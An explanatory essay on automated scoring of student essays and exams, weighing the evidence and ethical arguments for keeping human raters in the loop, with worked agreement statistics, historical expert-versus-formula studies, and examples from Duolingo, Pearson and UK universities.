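# Should humans stay in the loop when AI scores student work?

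## How student work is scored, and where a person can take part

Automated scoring uses computer programs to imitate the scores that people would give open-ended student work, such as short written answers and essays. Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer (2022), in *Digital Module 18*, a course for testing specialists, attribute its spread to speed and cost. Two large admissions tests, the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), have long used it for essays. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, have since made it possible for tasks for which nobody has built a dedicated program. Many testing programmes still keep a person somewhere in the process. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not accept AI as the sole means of setting a student's mark, as Joanna Williamson explains in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for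 the regulator.

People who score student work disagree with one another and make mistakes, so it isn't obvious what a person in the loop adds. The answer depends on what the person does. "Human in the loop" can mean an examiner who reads every script or one who looks at one script in fifty.

### How people score

A rater is a person who scores student work. British exam boards use the term "marker" or "examiner". Raters work from a rubric, or mark scheme, which sets out what earns credit. The scoring guides of TIMSS (2024), an international study of mathematics and science achievement, define the possible scores for each question, including any partial credit.

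Rubrics differ in how much they leave to the rater. Some name a single correct answer, and the rater only checks for a match. A points-based scheme lists elements that deserve credit, and the rater counts the ones present. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of performance, and the rater chooses the description that fits best, then decides on an exact mark within that level. For a one-word answer, as Williamson points out, experts do most of the judging before the exam, when they write the question and agree which synonyms to accept. For an essay, much of the judging happens while the rater reads.

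Testing organisations work hard to keep raters consistent. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL, describes the usual sequence. Staff write the rubric, prepare notes and annotated sample answers, train the raters, and test whether each can apply the rubric before letting them score. Supervisors then monitor the scores as they come in. One common check is to add answers with agreed scores to a rater's queue.

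Exam boards in England use a process called standardisation to bring examiners' marking into line with that of the principal examiner, the senior person responsible for the paper. Where a question allows a range of defensible marks, the principal examiner's mark is the standard by convention, because of seniority, and not because it is objectively correct. A second examiner does not see most scripts, because results have to come out within a few weeks at a bearable cost. One person's mark therefore normally stands unless a quality check or a query after results day prompts a review.

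### How machines score

The oldest kind of scoring program applies a fixed rule, such as one mark for "oxygen", perhaps one for a listed misspelling, and none for anything else. People use their judgment only when they write the rule.

Essays need a more flexible method, and for decades that meant feature-based engines. ETS describes these engines as working in two steps. First, an algorithm turns the response into features, which are numbers that describe the text. ETS's own engine, e-rater, has features for grammar, usage, spelling, organisation and sophistication of vocabulary, among others. A second algorithm then combines the features into a score, using weights that developers fit to match raters' scores on a training set as closely as possible. According to *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* (2022), from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers,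 the training set typically has thousands of responses per question, and at least two raters score each response independently. Human judgment therefore enters through both the training scores and the choice of features. Choosing features can be awkward because essay length, for example, may help to predict a rater's score even though the rubric doesn't reward length.

In the 2010s, researchers began moving to neural networks, which derive their own features from the data. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) describes the standard approach, in which developers take a language model such as Google's BERT, already trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tune it by training it further on essays with human scores. People no longer choose the features. Their judgment reaches the system only through the scored essays, and the system can learn any bias in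 those scores.

The newest approach does not require scored essays for training. A user gives a general-purpose language model the rubric and the student's response, sometimes with a few scored examples, and asks for a score. Human judgment affects the score through the rubric and the wording of the request. This approach suits an exam board that sets new questions every year, because the board has no scored answers to train a model on before the exam. A model used this way is not trained to match a particular panel of raters, though it may have biases from the text its developer trained it on.

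These systems also differ in how easily a person can check them. A feature-based engine gives the same response the same score every time, and if its formula is simple, an expert can trace how it produced the score. A generative model may score the same response differently on a second run, and nobody can tell from its internal workings why it gave a particular score. Most exam answers in England are still handwritten, so software must transcribe them before scoring begins. Williamson notes that transcription tools built on language models sometimes "correct" what the student wrote, which is a problem if the student's error was what needed to be scored.

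### Measuring agreement

Researchers mostly judge AI scoring by comparing the AI's scores with those of human raters. They use the same statistics that measure inter-rater agreement, which is how closely two raters' scores for the same work match.

Exact agreement is the share of responses to which both give the same score. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, whatever their level. Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual yardstick in essay scoring, asks how much smaller the differences are than chance would produce. It squares each difference first, so a gap of two points weighs four times as much as a gap of one:

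kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the paired scores ÷ average squared difference if the same scores were paired at random)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the invented example below, a rater and three engines score five essays on a scale from 1 to 6.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Exact agreement with rater | Correlation with rater | Quadratic weighted kappa |
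|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Engine A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Engine B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Engine C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Engine C has the highest exact agreement of the three, although it gives the best essay the lowest possible score. That one error of four points is 16 when squared, which averages to 3.2 over the five essays. Pairing the same scores at random would give an average of 4.0, so kappa is 1 − 3.2/4.0, or 0.20.

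Engine B always scores exactly one point higher than the rater, so its scores never match the rater's but correlate perfectly with them. Uto approximates kappa as the correlation multiplied by a factor that drops below 1 when the two sets of scores differ in their average or spread. For Engine B, the factor is 0.8. A school could fix Engine B by subtracting a point from every score, but that would not fix Engine C.

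Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one category is much more common than the others. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, among other things, whether individual criticisms taken from peer reviews of journal articles were correct. For some articles, two scientists judged the criticisms independently. They gave the same yes-or-no answer for 84.7% of 568 criticisms written by human reviewers, but Cohen's kappa, the unweighted version of the measure, was only 0.12.

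Two scientists can agree on most criticisms and still have a low kappa. Suppose each judges the same 100 criticisms and rejects ten, but only two of the rejected criticisms are the same. They both accept 82 and both reject two, so they agree on 84. If each had picked ten to reject at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because each accepts nearly everything. Kappa divides the two extra agreements by the 18 that were possible beyond chance, which gives 0.11.

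Kim and colleagues preferred Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected index, which is less affected when most judgments fall into one category. It came to 0.81 on the same judgments. Both figures are calculated correctly. The scientists usually agreed, but such a low kappa suggests they may seldom have agreed about which criticisms were wrong. Similarly, two raters marking an exam that nearly everyone passes might agree on 85% of scripts but rarely fail the same students, and a second opinion matters most for students who fail.

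There is no universal pass mark for any of these statistics. ETS asks each testing programme to justify its own threshold based on the test's purpose. The *Guidelines* give two kinds of example: exact agreement between engine and rater of at least 70%, or exact agreement no more than 5% below what two raters achieve with each other. The second threshold is lower when the raters agree less often.

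### True score, noise, bias and validity

Two scores can agree and both be wrong. Testing specialists usually define "wrong" using classical test theory, which treats every score as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average a piece of work would get from a very large number of qualified raters. Nobody observes it, but statisticians can use pairs of scores to estimate how much single scores tend to differ from it.

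Scoring errors can be noise or bias. Noise is random, as when a tired rater misreads a paragraph or a script happens to go to a strict rater rather than a lenient one. Bias is systematic, as when a scoring engine gives one group of students lower scores than others for equally good work. Averaging the scores of several raters reduces noise, with two independent raters halving its variance, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the raters share.

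In testing, reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between pieces of work rather than noise. Uto points out that even an engine that always outputs the true score cannot agree perfectly with human scores, because those contain noise. Its correlation with them can be no higher than the square root of the human scores' reliability, so if that reliability is 0.81, the highest possible correlation is 0.90.

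Uto checked the reasoning on simulated data, with 1,000 responses scored from 0 to 10 by two raters whose random errors had a standard deviation of two points. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.68 between the two raters and 0.89 between their average and the true scores. An engine that agrees with averaged human scores better than two raters agree with each other may therefore still be well short of perfect.

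The derivation is limited by its assumption that raters' errors are independent and cancel out on average. If every rater is a little too impressed by long words, the true score, which is an average over raters, will be a little too high for work that uses them, and no agreement statistic will reveal the bias.

An engine and a rater can also disagree in a different way from two raters. ETS argues that when a testing programme assigns scripts to raters at random, differences between the raters can be related to students' characteristics only by chance. Differences between an engine and a rater include the same random variation among raters, but may also include systematic differences. Two engines with the same kappa might therefore treat students quite differently, with one making errors at random and the other consistently marking down people who write in a second language. This is why guidance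 on automated scoring calls for separate results for different groups of students.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a score as a measure of what the test is meant to measure. Agreement with raters is part of that evidence and often the only part anyone reports. ETS points out that agreement is not enough, because reading and mathematics scores often correlate highly and nobody would use one in place of the other. A developer may claim that the engine predicts the score a rater would have given, replicates human scoring with its faults, captures some qualities of writing better than people and others worse, or improves on people overall. Williamson, drawing on earlier work at ETS, notes that agreement figures alone support only the claim of prediction. To show that an engine improves on raters, a developer must test it against something other than those raters' scores.

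### Where a person can take part

People shape every AI score through rubrics and training data, but a human in the loop is someone who helps produce or approve the scores themselves. The *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* name five approaches: fully automated scoring with no human review, fully automated scoring with some human review, partly automated scoring with some responses going to people, both a human and an automated score for each response, and scoring done entirely by people. The ITC/ATP committee offers the document as guidance, not mandatory rules. The table lists these approaches along with some variants from Williamson.

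| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Scores every response | Build and monitor the system; score no live responses |
| Sampling | Scores every response | Score or check a portion, to test the system as a whole |
| Routing | Scores most responses | Score the responses it is likely to get wrong |
| Full review | Scores every response | See each AI score and approve or change it |
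| Parallel scoring | Scores every response | Score the same responses without seeing the AI's score; examine large differences |
| Division by criterion | Scores some criteria of the rubric | Score the other criteria |
| Fully human | Produces no scores | Score every response |

Routing requires a way to tell which responses need a person. Filters can pick out blank or copied answers, unusually creative ones, and text written to trick the engine. They can also pick out answers that suggest a student is in danger, mainly so that the student can get help. A programme may also route all responses to a question to people if the engine has performed poorly on that question.

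Parallel scoring comes in several forms, which differ in whose score counts towards the result. Williamson, Xi and Breyer describe three in a 2012 framework that the Ofqual paper summarises (that paper is by a different Williamson). In the first, the automated score is a quality check. The programme compares it with a single rater's score and sends the response to a second rater if the gap is too wide. The second gives the two scores equal weight by averaging or adding them, and a wide gap can again bring in another rater. With averaging, an essay that gets 4 from the rater and 3 from the engine receives 3.5, but if the engine gives it 1, another rater reads it. The third treats the rater's score as one more feature and combines it with the automated score in a weighted formula, so the two don't necessarily count equally.

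A wide gap can also lead a programme to check the rater instead of the essay. If several such gaps appear in one examiner's work, the programme might send that examiner back for more standardisation, but people would still set every mark.

Some systems do not fit neatly into any row of the table. In similarity-based scoring, a person scores an answer once and the program gives the same score to later answers it identifies as equivalent. This works well for short questions about specific concepts. The scores come from a person's judgment, but that person never sees most of the answers. People are least involved in programmes where measurement specialists read no student work and only monitor the statistics of machine-scored questions for shifts in average scores or in how well a question separates strong students from weak ones. Williamson leaves open how far that would count as human review.

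## The case that human review must be justified like any other step

A testing programme that has people review its AI scores pays for their time and expects better scores in return. Critics of routine review want evidence for that expectation, because reviewers make errors too. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A programme should make its scores as accurate and as fair as its time and money allow.
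2. The right comparison for AI scoring is the human scoring that students get now, with all the errors of tired, hurried or lenient raters. No programme can employ an ideal rater.
3. Review uses time and money that the programme could spend elsewhere, and reviewers can replace good scores with bad ones.
4. A programme should therefore require review only where it has evidence that review improves scores by enough to be worth the cost.

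This conclusion only puts a burden of proof on human review, which a programme meets if it tests its reviewers and finds that they help. A much stronger conclusion is that programmes should remove people wherever AI scores match human ones. That requires two further premises: that a person and a machine together do no better than the machine alone, and that accuracy is the only reason to involve a person.

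Human review can make scores less accurate. Suppose an AI scores 100 essays and gets 90 right. A reviewer checks them all, corrects five of the ten errors, and changes six of the correct scores to wrong ones. The programme has paid for the review and now has 89 correct scores instead of 90. Even when review helps a little, the time it takes matters. Reviewing 100,000 essays at three minutes each takes 5,000 hours, enough to spend ten minutes on each of the 30,000 that look most doubtful. In her paper for Ofqual, Williamson calls it challenging to add human review without cancelling the efficiency gains that made AI attractive.

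People who defend parts of this argument don't necessarily want to remove human raters. In *Will a machine soon be doing your marking?*, Niemtus and Parker (2022) interviewed Moktar Alqaderi, a former teacher who developed an essay-scoring tool called Progressay. He said the tool was at least as reliable as an expert examiner, and cited an Ofqual paper that put the reliability of real examiners at just 52% in some subjects. Yet he calls Progressay a "grading assistant", and teachers can override its scores.

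Others put the burden of proof on AI scoring. IELTS, an English test that universities use in admissions, holds that a provider must prove a new scoring method at least as accurate and reliable as its current standard before introducing it. The two demands are compatible, since a programme needs evidence about AI before replacing raters with it and evidence about human review before adding it to AI scoring. They conflict only when evidence is missing and the programme has to choose a default. The sensible default depends on what the scores decide, because an unnecessary review wastes money, while leaving out a necessary one can deprive a student of a university place.

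### The older dispute over experts and formulas

Psychologists have had a similar argument since the 1950s about whether an expert or a formula should combine the facts of a case to predict what someone will do. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the research back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists, making their own forecasts, did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

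A 1943 study by Sarbin is closer to education. College counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students, and so did a formula with two inputs, an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus personality and interest inventories, further test scores, and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades significantly worse.

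In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of expert judgment with a statistical formula and found that the formula did at least as well in every one. By 1996, he and Grove had 136 such studies of health and human behaviour. They counted one side as better only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct predictions. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in eight, and the two were roughly level in the other 64, although the experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

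Nearly half the studies were therefore ties, so the practical conclusion depends on how one counts them. Meehl and Grove thought it fair to credit ties to the formula because it usually costs less. This is an early form of the burden-of-proof argument, which holds that an expert who adds no accuracy is not worth paying for. They also rejected the reply that professionals "use both" methods, since a decision about one person still requires some way of combining the facts. Similarly, when a reviewer disagrees with an AI score, the programme needs a rule for whose score counts. Unlike a parole board, it can also average the two.

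A parole forecast can be checked against whether the parolee reoffends, but no later event reveals that an essay deserved 4 out of 6. The benchmark for an essay is the true score, which is itself an average of raters' judgments, so no outside event can show that an engine was right and all the raters were wrong. Later university grades can help validate an admissions test as a whole, but how well the test predicts them depends on the choice of questions and much else besides the scoring.

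One of the older studies comes closer to essay scoring. In 1941 Wittman compared psychiatrists' forecasts of how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy with a scale of 30 weighted ratings. Hospital staff also judged the outcomes. Grove and Meehl suspected that the forecasts had biased those judgments in the psychiatrists' favour, but the scale still did much better, identifying 90% of the patients who went into remission against the psychiatrists' 52%. However, much of what went into the scale was human judgment, which the formula only added up. An essay-scoring engine also has to read the essays, so the research on formulas supports it less directly than the lopsided results suggest.

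### Whether machines face a double standard

The demand to compare AI with real raters also has a parallel in philosophy. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that people expect machines to be more transparent than human decision-makers have ever been. For example, it cites a House of Lords committee that in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. The committee was willing to delay deployment of some systems until they could give such an explanation.

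People do give reasons, but Zerilli and colleagues point out that those reasons may not be what caused the decision. Intuition and first impressions influence judgments, and people then construct a justification they sincerely believe. Even a judge who explains how much weight each factor received cannot explain how their own brain arrived at those weights. A rater might say that an essay lost marks for thin evidence when untidy handwriting had already lowered the rater's expectations.

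Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a machine's explanation should meet the same standard as a person's. It should cover which factors counted, how much they counted, and what would have changed the result. They would match scrutiny to the stakes. For low-stakes decisions, it might be enough for a person to be qualified or a machine to be certified. High-stakes decisions call for regular performance checks, whether a person or a machine makes them. On that view, an exam board should monitor its examiners and its scoring engine equally closely.

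They write about transparency and do not argue for taking people out of decisions. They even allow that a double standard "would probably be justified" if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators could then reasonably demand its best. By that reasoning, if scoring engines were far better than people, that would be a reason to regulate the engines more strictly.

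Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as machines but denies that the two kinds of opacity are equally safe. Human opacity is stable, much the same from person to person, and familiar from long experience. AI systems vary widely and change fast, so they may fail in ways nobody has seen. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

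Hill's main examples are catastrophic AI and new forms of discrimination, but the point applies to exams. Boards have long known that some examiners are strict and that examiners get tired, and they designed standardisation and monitoring to deal with those faults. Those checks may miss the faults of a new language model, which is a good reason to demand more evidence about the model before using it. But only a test of reviewers can show whether a person reading each score would notice an unfamiliar fault.

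### Scale

Comparing one rater with one engine leaves out how each performs as the workload grows. No More Marking, a British company, runs assessments in which teachers pick the better of two scripts and an algorithm turns their choices into a ranking. Its *What do you prefer* argues that asking people to judge more work, or to judge it faster, makes their judgments worse, and that hiring more people runs into shortages of trained staff. A machine can take on more work without losing quality. The company therefore considers it unfair to compare average machine performance with average human performance, let alone with the best human performance. A school can't count on average human performance for every essay, because some essays will be marked by teachers who are tired or rushed.

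Scale also multiplies mistakes, because a harsh examiner affects a few hundred scripts while a fault in an engine affects every script with the feature that triggers it. No More Marking makes a related point about cheating, using the example of an insurer that found that customers who bought fresh fennel made fewer home insurance claims. If the insurer cut premiums for fennel buyers and word got out, people would buy fennel for the discount, and buying it would no longer predict fewer claims. Older essay-scoring engines had the same weakness with length, which tends to go with quality until students learn that longer essays earn higher marks.

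No More Marking's answer is to keep checking the AI against expert judgment. It uses the scaling argument to reduce the human share of the work, but it does not recommend full automation. It advises schools to have teachers make 10% of the comparisons and the AI 90%. Two people still see every piece of writing, which implies about 20 comparisons per piece in all. The teachers make fresh comparisons rather than approving the AI's, so their judgments can expose its errors as well as contribute to the result.

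### Language tests that rely on machine scores

English-language tests come closest to putting the strong conclusion into practice. One is the Duolingo English Test (DET), which applicants take online for university admission. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) states, "All answers on the DET are scored by AI." Elsewhere Duolingo explains that fixed rules score most of the reading and listening questions, so AI scoring in the usual sense applies to speaking and writing. Two models score those responses, both trained on thousands of answers that human examiners had scored.

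People still do a good deal at Duolingo:

- Trained proctors review every test session individually, mainly for security, and no result goes out until they approve the test.
- Proctors check every spoken response for a good-faith effort, and they look at answers that the AI has flagged as off-topic or gibberish.
- Staff monitor the scoring data and compare results across groups defined by first language, gender and country.

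According to Duolingo, none of these people decides how good a test taker's English is. Universities do receive recorded speaking and writing samples with the scores, so an admissions officer can form an opinion. The test's technical manual, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), uses "human in the loop" for the whole range of human involvement in building and managing AI systems, so a test can fit that description even if no one reviews any of its scores.

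Duolingo defends its AI scoring on the grounds that its models agree with human raters about 85% of the time, roughly as often as two raters agree with each other, and concludes that AI scoring is "just as reliable". Equal agreement doesn't establish this, because it can hide a bias against some groups, so the company's separate checks on groups matter more than the 85%. The conclusion also covers only the tasks that Duolingo has chosen to set. *Testing Academic Language Proficiency* (Cushing, 2025) compared Duolingo's test with TOEFL and found that a commitment to automated question-writing and scoring limits how fully such a test can represent academic English. ETS, a competitor of Duolingo, published the report, but regardless of the publisher, a programme can make machine scoring accurate by avoiding questions that machines score badly.

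Duolingo has also studied the human proctors it kept and found that their decisions varied, with some judging too many test takers to be looking away from the screen. Agreement improved as the company retrained the outliers, introduced automated tools and tracked variability each month. About 90% of proctors agreed with the plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism, which could mean that the detector is good or that proctors defer to it.

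Pearson has moved towards more human scoring in PTE Academic, a rival English test that it still calls primarily AI-scored. *PTE changes 2025* describes how the AI scores every response and a person also scores the content for seven of the 22 question types, including essays and spoken summaries of lectures. That person sees only the response and uses the same scale. If the two scores differ, a second person decides.

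Pearson uses human raters to judge meaning but leaves pronunciation and fluency entirely to the machine. It presents this as a protection, because no rater can mark a test taker down for an accent. In its announcement, Pearson says the combination gives "the most accurate score" but doesn't provide the figures a critic of routine review would want, showing how much accuracy the raters add.

### Why human error does not make people redundant

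The argument for the strong conclusion is weakest where it infers from people's errors that they add nothing. A human rater who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the result if the two make different mistakes.

Suppose neither is biased and the AI's errors have a variance of 1, variance being the average squared error. If the programme averages the AI's score with a rater's, then:

variance of the average = (AI variance + rater variance + 2 × covariance) ÷ 4

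The covariance measures how much the two tend to err in the same direction on the same essay. It is zero when their errors are unrelated. The table gives three invented cases and also shows the result if the programme weights the two scores optimally instead of equally.

| Rater's error variance | Correlation between the errors | Variance with equal weights | Variance with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
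| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.95 |

In the top row, the rater's error variance is twice the AI's, yet averaging their scores removes a quarter of the AI's error variance. Including a much worse rater makes the combined score less accurate than the AI's if the two are weighted equally, but more accurate if the rater has a small enough weight. Most of the benefit disappears when the errors are correlated, as in the bottom row. Correlated errors are a real possibility in full review, because AI trained on human scores may share raters' biases and a reviewer who sees the AI's score first may be drawn towards it. Parallel scoring avoids the second problem.

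Averages also hide rare, severe errors. No More Marking notes that changing one or two pixels can make image-recognition software misidentify a picture that looks unchanged to a person. If an essay engine has similar weaknesses, a human rater who is less accurate on average might still catch an absurd score at a glance. How often reviewers do so in practice has to be measured and can't be inferred from human fallibility alone.

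The strong conclusion also assumes that review exists only to make scores more accurate. Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise among the risks of reducing human marking, and a programme that no longer employs raters may struggle to find people qualified to check its engine. Pontus Stenetorp, a computer scientist at University College London, told Niemtus and Parker that a school can hold a teacher responsible for a bad mark but can't fire the AI.

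## The case that a person should decide every mark that matters

Several reasons for having a person decide the marks that count towards a qualification or a university place would still stand even if AI scored as accurately as a good examiner. One is Stenetorp's complaint that nobody can fire the AI.

But not all of these reasons support a person deciding every mark. Suppose a university has an engine that scores essays as accurately as its lecturers do. It could ask a lecturer to read each essay and decide the mark, or it could let the engine set the marks, accept responsibility for them, and have a lecturer re-mark any essay whose mark a student appeals. Automated marking with appeals would be much cheaper, so anyone who wants a person to decide every mark has to show what students would lose under it.

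### Who answers for a mark

A scoring engine has no job or reputation to lose, but an exam board has a reputation and can replace a bad engine. Public exams already rely on this kind of accountability, because candidates never meet their examiners and the board deals with complaints. Williamson says the public sees the examiner and the board as jointly accountable, and that people may find accountability harder to follow once an engine is involved. The need for someone to face the consequences of bad marking is therefore a reason to have a responsible institution, but not necessarily to have a person decide each mark.

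Appeals help only the students who suspect a mistake. If an AI marker undervalues a certain style of argument, thousands of students may lose marks without any of them having reason to suspect it. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a Cambridge-led research project, warns that people may not easily catch AI errors and that universities may have to revise their appeals procedures no matter how they use AI in marking. No More Marking concedes in *The ethics of AI assessment* that exam systems' procedures for handling human errors don't work with AI, and says it is building new ones.

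Accountability also involves giving reasons. Stenetorp told Niemtus and Parker that a person can explain a judgment but a sufficiently powerful AI can't. Zerilli and colleagues would reply that the reasons people give may not be what caused their decisions. Even so, *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* distinguishes causal explanations from reason explanations. Software can sometimes give a causal explanation by showing which features of an essay raised its score. A reason explanation, on one philosophical view, shows why the decision looked right to whoever made it, so it requires a decision-maker with concerns and beliefs. Black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet that condition. Language models write fluent justifications for their scores, but according to research on GPT-4 that Williamson cites, these may not reflect how the model arrived at the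 score.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, adds that giving reasons affects what people do next. An examiner who tells a student that she lost marks for unsupported claims will feel some pressure to penalise such claims in the next essay too. An AI explanation system doesn't influence the AI's later marking in this way.

Still, a student who asks why an essay got 58 mostly wants to know whether it deserved 58. A lecturer who didn't give the original mark can read the essay against the rubric and defend the mark or change it. With automated marking and appeals, every student who asks can therefore get reasons, but the others have no assurance that anyone had a reason for their marks. That is a loss for those who think every student is owed a considered decision, though a smaller one in public exams, where most candidates already get a grade and no comments.

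### Whether human failings excuse opaque machines

Defenders of AI often point out that human minds are opaque too. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objected in 2021 that they consider only individual minds. A judge may be biased or inconsistent, but societies design judicial procedures to offset individual judges' weaknesses as far as possible. Williamson sees the same pattern in exams, where boards train, standardise and monitor examiners because they expect mistakes. On this view, the safeguards exist because humans are fallible, so human fallibility doesn't justify regulating AI leniently.

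Maclure bases the demand for explanations on public reason, John Rawls's idea that people who exercise public power should justify their decisions in terms that citizens with different outlooks can accept. Da Silva, writing about medicine, replies that AI can meet this standard without being explainable in any strong sense, because public bodies can check its accuracy and safety. The equivalent for exams would be a regulator that tests a scoring engine before and during its use. If Da Silva is right, institutions can provide what Maclure asks for without a person deciding each mark. Maclure's own examples partly support this, since the safeguards are institutional and most exam scripts get only one reading.

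Some of those safeguards would be hard to transfer to AI. In standardisation, a senior examiner can explain why a script is worth 14 and not 17, and other examiners can apply that reasoning to later scripts. A developer can rewrite an AI's instructions or adjust its settings, but the effects are less predictable. Williamson cites a study in which researchers turned down the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, expecting more consistent marks, but the marks became more variable for some models and some groups of students.

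Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, argues that doctors should use AI only if people can understand it and hold someone accountable for it. One objection is that doctors are opaque too. Adams replies that other people can often explain a doctor's decision by looking at the norms the doctor absorbed in training, even if the doctor can't state them. He sees no reason to insist that the explanation come from the decision-maker.

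His example of what can go wrong with AI is a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die. It learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, because the hospitals in its data had treated them aggressively in intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent home the patients who most needed treatment. Doctors could spot that mistake, but the model might contain others that no one would recognise.

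Applied to marking, the argument is that a lecturer who can't quite say why an essay is worth 58 may still be following the rubric and the conventions of the subject, and a colleague can recognise this. The argument is stronger for ordinary marks than for mistaken ones. If a tired lecturer gives the same essay 48, a colleague can use the rubric to show that the mark is wrong, but not to explain how the mistake happened. The colleague could use the rubric in the same way to show that an AI's 48 is wrong.

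Adams's objection is also limited to opaque AI. An older feature-based engine with a simple formula might satisfy him, at least if experts could explain its scores to students. His argument is a reason to prefer people to opaque AI, but it is compatible with letting a transparent engine set marks on its own.

### The reader students expect

Researchers whom Williamson cites describe public exams as a social contract, in which students submit to standardised tests on the promise that employers and universities will value the results. Students in England also expect experts who understand their work to judge it. Williamson calls this a legitimate expectation, one based on an explicit promise or an established practice. She sees the strong reactions to England's assessment changes during the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning about altering the terms of the contract.

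The contract affects which errors people will tolerate. One of those researchers, Newton, argues that the public forgives random error more readily than bias, because exams exist to replace nepotism and bribery in distributing opportunities, and random error favours nobody in particular. A scoring engine with half the random error of human marking but a small bias against one group could therefore be more accurate overall and still less acceptable to the public.

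Students expect a person to mark their work because that has been the practice, so their expectation can change when the practice does. A university that announced automated marking before students applied would break no promise to them. The expectation is therefore a strong argument against switching without notice but a weak one against automated marking itself.

Telling students that a machine will score their work doesn't make up for the loss of a human reader. Williamson repeats a question from two assessment researchers, Bennett and Zhang, about what happens to writing when the writer knows the audience can't really understand or react to it. Students might stop trying to persuade anyone and write in whatever bland or flowery style the scoring engine rewards. Williamson treats this as an open question that would take monitoring over time to answer.

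Jonnie Noakes, director of teaching and learning at Eton College, took part in early trials of the essay-scoring tool Progressay and was impressed. But he told Niemtus and Parker that he wouldn't use it for all his marking, because pupils work harder for a teacher who takes an interest in them, and his annotations show them that he has understood what they wrote. Rebecca Mace, an education lecturer and consultant for Progressay, said that teachers often discover that a pupil is struggling personally from what the pupil hands in or doesn't.

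Copeland (2026) points out in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* that feedback is one of the main ways university students get access to a lecturer's expertise. He also shows why lecturers are tempted to hand it over to AI. If 50 students each write 1,500 words and get 200 words of feedback, the lecturer has to read and write a total of 85,000 words for one assignment, almost the length of *1984*.

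These are reasons for a person to read every piece of work, which doesn't happen under automated marking with appeals. But that person doesn't have to set the mark, since a teacher could read and comment on an essay while an engine scored it. The loss from having no human reader is also smallest in public exams, where marks matter most, because the examiner is a stranger who sends back no comments.

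### What students and staff say

OPRAISE tested AI on psychology essays and found its marks not yet good enough. It also held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students from three British universities. Staff and students valued contact with each other and saw marking as part of it. One student said that someone who worked hard and got terrible feedback from AI might feel that "their work hasn't been received by anyone of importance".

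According to the report, some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment*, a summary of the same research, says "many" instead. There were only 11 students, so the difference can't be more than a few people. Groups this small are useful for learning why people object, but not for estimating how many do.

The researchers also showed participants feedback written by people and by AI. When the two were similar in length, participants struggled to tell which was which. Once they knew, they disagreed about which was better. Some argued for longer and more detailed feedback, which AI readily produces, and others said such feedback might put them off. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) says that "not everyone appreciated" the AI's feedback after learning its source.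 OPRAISE gives no ratings from before and after participants found out, so its report doesn't show how many changed their minds or in which direction. A better test would give the same feedback to two groups and tell only one who or what wrote it.

People may prefer human feedback because they value the attention behind it, so their preference isn't necessarily prejudice, even if they can't tell human feedback from AI feedback. People also care whether a friend wrote a letter of condolence, even if a stranger could have written the same words. A comparison of unlabelled feedback can't measure how much that attention matters to them.

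Some of the hostility was towards universities. Staff suspected that their employers would use AI to cut jobs, and students weren't sure they were getting value for money. This is a problem for automated marking with appeals, under which students must trust the institution where they might once have trusted a lecturer. Some participants also agreed that describing the system as "a specialised marking tool" with high reliability might inspire more confidence than calling it "AI marking".

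Participants tolerated differences between human markers, and sometimes welcomed them, but were less forgiving of inconsistency in AI. Staff, students and the project's advisers agreed that AI should never determine the final mark. However, the report says that using AI as the primary marker, with people marking only a sample, could become acceptable if the systems improve.

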